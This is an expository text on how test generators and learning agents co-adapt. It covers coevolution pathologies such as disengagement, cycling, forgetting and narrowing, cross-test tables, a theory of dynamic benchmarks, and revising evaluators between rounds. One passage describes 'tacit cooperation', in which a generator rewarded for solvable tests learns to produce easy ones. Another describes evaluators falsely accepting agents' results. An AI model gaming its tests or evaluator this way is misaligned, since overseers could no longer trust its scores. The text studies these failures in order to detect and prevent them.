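Most of what we know about co-adaptation comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that do best. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes an early success, in which Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. The search kept getting stuck and overfitting, and it produced notable results only after Hillis evolved the test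 cases as well. Each network then scored points for the test cases it sorted, and each test case scored points for the networks that failed to sort it.

### Three games with numbers

An observer can see a robot's scores but not its true ability. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) avoids this problem by studying games whose players are just numbers. Higher numbers are always better, so we can see whether players that keep winning are improving.

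In the simplest game, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the larger number wins. Noble's lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes this game played between two populations of 25. When each player met 15 opponents from the other population, both populations reached the maximum. When each player met just one, the populations periodically *disengaged*, meaning that the contests stopped distinguishing better players from worse ones.

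Suppose each agent and test is a number, and the higher number wins a contest. If the agents are 40, 42 and 45 and the tests are 60, 61 and 63, the tests win every contest, so 45 scores no better than 40, and 63 no better than 60. Both sides then change at random until their ranges happen to overlap again. Such uninformative scores are less likely when each agent or test meets more opponents. An agent that can beat a tenth of the tests has a 79% chance of winning at least once in 15 contests, but only a 10% chance of winning a single contest.

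In another game, each player is a list of numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number at the position where the two differ most. So (10, 1, 1) beats (5, 5, 5) despite its lower total, because the largest gap is between 10 and 5. Noble's version, with ten numbers per player, produced *narrowing*, in which players specialised in a few numbers at a time and no good all-rounders evolved.

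The third game reverses the rule, so the position where two players are closest decides. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give an example with two numbers per player. By this rule, (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), which beats (2, 1), which beats (0, 0), as in rock-paper-scissors. A series of wins can therefore lead downhill:

| Newcomer | Opponent | Closest numbers | Winner |
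|---|---|---|---|
| Test (6, 3) | Agent (5, 5) | 6 and 5 | Test |
| Agent (4, 4) | Test (6, 3) | 4 and 3 | Agent |
| Test (5, 2) | Agent (4, 4) | 5 and 4 | Test |
| Agent (3, 3) | Test (5, 2) | 3 and 2 | Agent |

Each new agent beat the newest test, but the agents went from (5, 5) to (3, 3), which is worse on both numbers. Noble reports that in the ten-number version, this rule could lower the players' true quality.

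However, the table shows an unlucky path. Funes and Pujals analysed a very simple search that changes a player slightly at random and keeps the change if the new player beats the old one. They proved that this search improves at a steady average rate in the two-number game. Half of the winning changes raise both numbers. The other half, like every step in the table, raise one number slightly and lower the other by more. On average, the gains are larger than the losses. Four steps like those in the table would occur in a row about once in 16 tries.

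The same search can fail in other games. If the winning directions balance exactly, it wanders at random forever, and in some games it gets steadily worse. So co-adaptation can succeed, but a series of wins isn't evidence that it has.

### The same failures in a test loop

Suppose the generator finds in round 1 that the mug robot fails when the handle faces the wall, and the team trains the robot to grasp the rim instead. Handle tests are now easy, so the generator switches to slippery mugs, and the robot learns to squeeze harder. This training doesn't reward grasping the rim, so that skill may fade, which is called *forgetting*. The generator then finds the handle problem again, and the training that fixes it may weaken the robot's grip on slippery mugs. If the two weaknesses keep alternating, the loop is *cycling*, even though the team can record a successful repair in every round.

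Disengagement is a particular risk for robots because making a test harder is much easier than learning to pass it. Moving a mug out of reach takes one edit, while learning a new grasp can take thousands of episodes. Once every version of the robot scores 0%, or every version scores 100%, the team can't use the scores to pick the best version, and the generator can't use them to find tests close to the limit of the robot's ability.

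To prevent impossible tests, designers often reward the generator only for tests that the agent can solve. This can lead to *tacit cooperation*, in which the generator produces easy tests because they raise both programs' scores. The two programs need not communicate or plan for this to happen. Suppose a robot succeeds in 40% of kitchens where the mug's handle faces the wall and 98% of kitchens where the mug stands alone beside an open cupboard. A generator that earns a point for every solved test will learn to produce the second kind.

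Rewarding the generator for a 50% success rate doesn't fully solve the problem, because a batch in which half the tests are trivial and half are impossible also averages 50% and reveals nothing. Scoring each test separately, as learnability does, rules out that batch. But a test in which a mug falls off a wobbly shelf half the time, whatever the robot does, would still get the highest possible learnability.

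### Four robots and four rounds of tests

In this invented example, the generator writes 200 tests in each round on which the current robot succeeds about 60% of the time. The team then trains the robot on them, which produces the next version. Afterwards, all four versions, A1 to A4, attempt all four rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **60%** | 30% | 20% | 55% |
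| A2 | 85% | **60%** | 35% | 30% |
| A3 | 70% | 88% | **60%** | 25% |
| A4 | 45% | 70% | 86% | **60%** |

The numbers in bold are the ones the team sees while the loop is running, when the newest robot is run on the newest tests. They stay at 60% because the generator targets 60%, and they would do so whether the robot was improving, staying the same or getting worse.

The columns are more informative because each column uses the same tests throughout. On the round 1 tests, success rises from 60% to 85% after training, then falls to 70% and 45%. A4 does worse on these tests than A1, which had no training in the loop. The difference is 15 points with a standard error of about 5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

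On the round 4 tests, A1 nearly matches A4, while A2 and A3 do far worse. The robot seems to have lost an ability that A1 had, then regained it. The comparison is slightly unfair to A4, because the generator chose them to target A4's failures, not A1's. Even so, three rounds of training have produced little visible progress on these tests.

An average would hide all this, because the versions average 41%, 53%, 61% and 65% across the four rounds, which looks like steady improvement. But A2 might be the better robot for a household where handles often face the wall.

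Cliff and Miller introduced this kind of cross-test in 1995, for simulated pursuers and evaders. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) explain in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* that the best individual of each generation competes against the best opponents from its own and every earlier generation. That fills in only the diagonal and the half of the table below it, so it would have missed A1's result on round 4. Bader-Natal and Pollack state in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that two values in such a table are comparable only if either the agent or the test stays the same, which rules out comparing values along the diagonal, where both change.

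The pattern in a larger table can still be ambiguous. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. In one set-up, the populations cycled about every 40 generations, which appeared as diagonal stripes in the plotted results. Irregular cycling produced a patchwork of blocks that could also come from random drift. Of 22 published plots they found, ten showed this patchwork and none showed regular stripes.

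They also recorded what the players did in each generation, to distinguish cycling from drift. A robot team could also log how often the robot grasps the rim. If rim grasps disappear when the generator drops handle tests and return when it brings those tests back, the robot is probably cycling.

### When further rounds stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied this question mathematically. Their model concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels to examples, but it has the same structure as a test loop:

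1. Fit a classifier to the current data. It may be wrong on a small share ε of them.
2. Have people find the cases in ordinary use that it gets wrong.
3. Make the next data set from equal parts of the original data and each earlier classifier's mistakes, then repeat.

After three rounds, the three classifiers vote on each case. If ε is 1% and the original data match ordinary use, the first classifier is wrong on at most 1% of cases. Those mistakes make up half of the second data set, so the second classifier can repeat at most 2% of them without exceeding its own 1% error limit. The first two are therefore wrong together on at most 0.02% of cases. Similar reasoning gives at most 0.03% for the first and third, and 0.06% for the second and third. The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, so it fails on at most 0.11% of cases, the sum of these three limits.

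Three rounds thus reduce the error from around ε to around ε². More rounds needn't reduce it further, because each set of old mistakes becomes a smaller part of the data. Once there are 100 equal parts, a classifier can forget one part entirely, getting all of it wrong, and still stay within its allowed 1% error. Shirali and colleagues show that for some problems the vote can remain wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases, or 0.00125% when ε is 1%, however many rounds follow.

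The proof concerns the worst case, and the gap between 0.11% and 0.00125% is large, so it doesn't show that a fourth round is useless in practice. The paper therefore also reports simulations of the process, 100 on the images of CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. In both cases, the error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. Runs that started well stayed good, and extra rounds didn't rescue the ones that started badly.

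The guarantee is also limited for robots because it applies to the vote, not to the newest classifier. A team normally deploys only its newest robot, and three robots' movements are hard to combine by a vote.

Wrong labels make the outcome worse. Suppose 2% of cases have random labels. A classifier will get about half of them wrong, or 1% of all cases. If its mistakes on correctly labelled cases make up another 0.5% of all cases, two-thirds of the mistakes that people collect will come from the randomly labelled ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that later data sets can concentrate on such cases and stop representing ordinary use. Faulty success predicates and impossible tests could have the same effect in a test loop.

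A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times, each time adding the mistakes of the earlier votes to the starting data, and then combines the three votes. This reduces the error to around ε³. With ε at 1%, that is on the order of one case in a million instead of one in 10,000, but it takes nine rounds of data collection.

Dynabench-style experiments with people are too short to test the theory over long periods. As of 2022, Shirali and colleagues knew of none with more than 20 rounds. They interpreted the results to that point as showing that collecting examples meant to fool a model doesn't necessarily make later models better or more robust.

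### Recent systems in which both sides learn

*GenEnv* (2025) describes a system that trains a language-model agent together with the simulator that generates its tasks. The simulator is rewarded for generating tasks that match the agent's current ability, not for defeating the agent. The agent's past performance determines which tasks come next.

This design guards against disengagement. But if the simulator matches the difficulty to the agent, the agent's success rate will stay roughly constant, like the diagonal in the table. An improving agent and a cycling one could then have the same score inside the loop, so only tests from outside it can distinguish them. The same applies to *Digital Red Queen* (2026), in which a language model evolves small programs that fight constantly changing opponents for control of a simulated computer.

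There is very little evidence about what happens with embodied agents over many rounds. Yeo and colleagues have not yet retrained their robot on the flats that their system rearranges. RoboCoEvo retrained its policies, but for only two rounds on RoboTwin. EnactToM and CUA-SEE made their tests harder while the agents stayed the same, so those results can't show forgetting or cycling. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* concludes that current demonstrations, which mostly involve limited sets of tasks and short deployments, don't yet guarantee continual improvement across arbitrary homes and robots.

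### Archives, populations and frozen rounds

Each failure leaves a different pattern in a table of agents and rounds, especially if the table has an extra column for random tests:

| Failure | Pattern in the table | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A column rises, then falls | Add old tests to the training |
| Cycling | A column rises and falls repeatedly | Train on the alternating weaknesses together |
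| Disengagement | A whole column is near 0% or 100% | Change the difficulty until the agents' scores differ |
| Narrowing | Scores rise on one kind of test but not on random tests | Reserve part of each round for random tests |
| Tacit cooperation | Old agents do as well as the newest one on new tests | Use another agent or a planner to judge solvability and difficulty |

To fill in the table, the team has to keep old tests and old agents. The number of cells grows with the square of the number of rounds, so the full table takes 80,000 episodes after 20 rounds of 200 tests. Bader-Natal and Pollack suggest keeping only every fourth round, which reduces the total to 5,000 episodes. They also suggest keeping a moving window of the last five rounds, which reduces it to 35,000 but would miss a weakness that returns after eight rounds. A small anchor set can provide an early warning between full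 cross-tests.

Archived tests can also help prevent forgetting if the robot continues to train on them, but they shouldn't crowd out new tests. If training draws equally from all the rounds so far, only 5% of the tests in round 20 will be new. A fixed split avoids this, for example half new tests, a quarter from the archive and a quarter drawn at random. The team also needs to keep some archived tests out of training and use them only for measurement.

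Random tests are worth including. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues) starts from an earlier finding that, in learning to play games, simple evolution against random opponents produced players that generalised better than those from competitive co-evolution. Random tests also reach conditions that the generator has stopped visiting.

An archive can't prevent every kind of cycling. Funes and Pujals examined a search that accepts a new player only if it beats all of a series of recent ones, and it still wandered at random in perfectly balanced games. This is usually less of a problem for robots, because one robot may well be able to learn both to grasp a rim and to hold a slippery mug, whereas no single move in rock-paper-scissors beats all the others.

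Keeping several agents also protects against narrowing, because a test that exploits one agent's peculiarity often won't work against the others. Noble discusses a selection rule that preserves different strengths by discarding an agent only if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This rule would discard none of the four robots in the earlier table, since each beats every other on at least one round. In poker, where success depends heavily on who else is playing, a search using this rule outperformed ordinary co-evolution. With noisy robot scores, the rule needs a margin, or it will keep nearly every agent.

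The generator's reward can change too. Noble suggests rewarding tests for how well they separate stronger from weaker agents instead of for how many agents they defeat. A test that every agent fails then gets no reward. A similar change that made the tests less aggressive reduced disengagement in simulations based on Hillis's sorting networks.

Finally, the two sides should take turns, which makes it easier to tell why a score changed. A round can run in this order:

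1. Freeze the generator and the evaluator (the success predicates and any judges), and train the agent.
2. Freeze the agent, then run it on new, archived and random tests.
3. Correct the evaluator if necessary, and rescore the stored episodes from earlier rounds.
4. Let the generator write the next tests.

Step 3 matters because an evaluator can become outdated, as RoboCoEvo's failure detectors did once the policy had changed. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to revise an evaluator between rounds, for software agents that do tasks such as organising files. A language model first uses each task's instruction to write examples of correct, wrong and nearly correct results. It then writes the evaluator, a program that has to tell these results apart. The evaluator doesn't change while the system tries different ways of doing the task.

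Between rounds, the system compares a strong agent's result with a weaker agent's result that the evaluator wrongly accepted. If they differ in a way that matters for the instruction, the system turns the difference into a pair of new test cases. A revised evaluator replaces the old one only if it judges the new pair correctly and, to prevent regressions, gives the same verdicts as before on all the earlier cases.

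The benchmark's human-written verifier measured the outcome but did not guide the search for better methods. On 30 file tasks, the number completed rose from 6 to 18 with GLM-5.2 and from 27 to 30 with Claude. The generated evaluators agreed with the verifier on 113 of 122 later results from the agents. They wrongly accepted three of GLM-5.2's results, and the revisions corrected all three errors.

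Some of GLM-5.2's improvement may come just from making more attempts, since the search allowed up to 75 per task. The gains are also on the same 30 tasks the system used for its search, so they don't show that the improved methods would work on other tasks.

Although the external verifier was outside the search, its results determined which evaluators were good enough to use and revealed the three false acceptances that led to revisions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a system without such a verifier would need another way to detect these errors. They describe a related system that replaces its evaluator only after checking the new one against held-out correct answers. For robots, people could provide those answers by judging a random sample of episodes in every round, including episodes the evaluator counted as successes.
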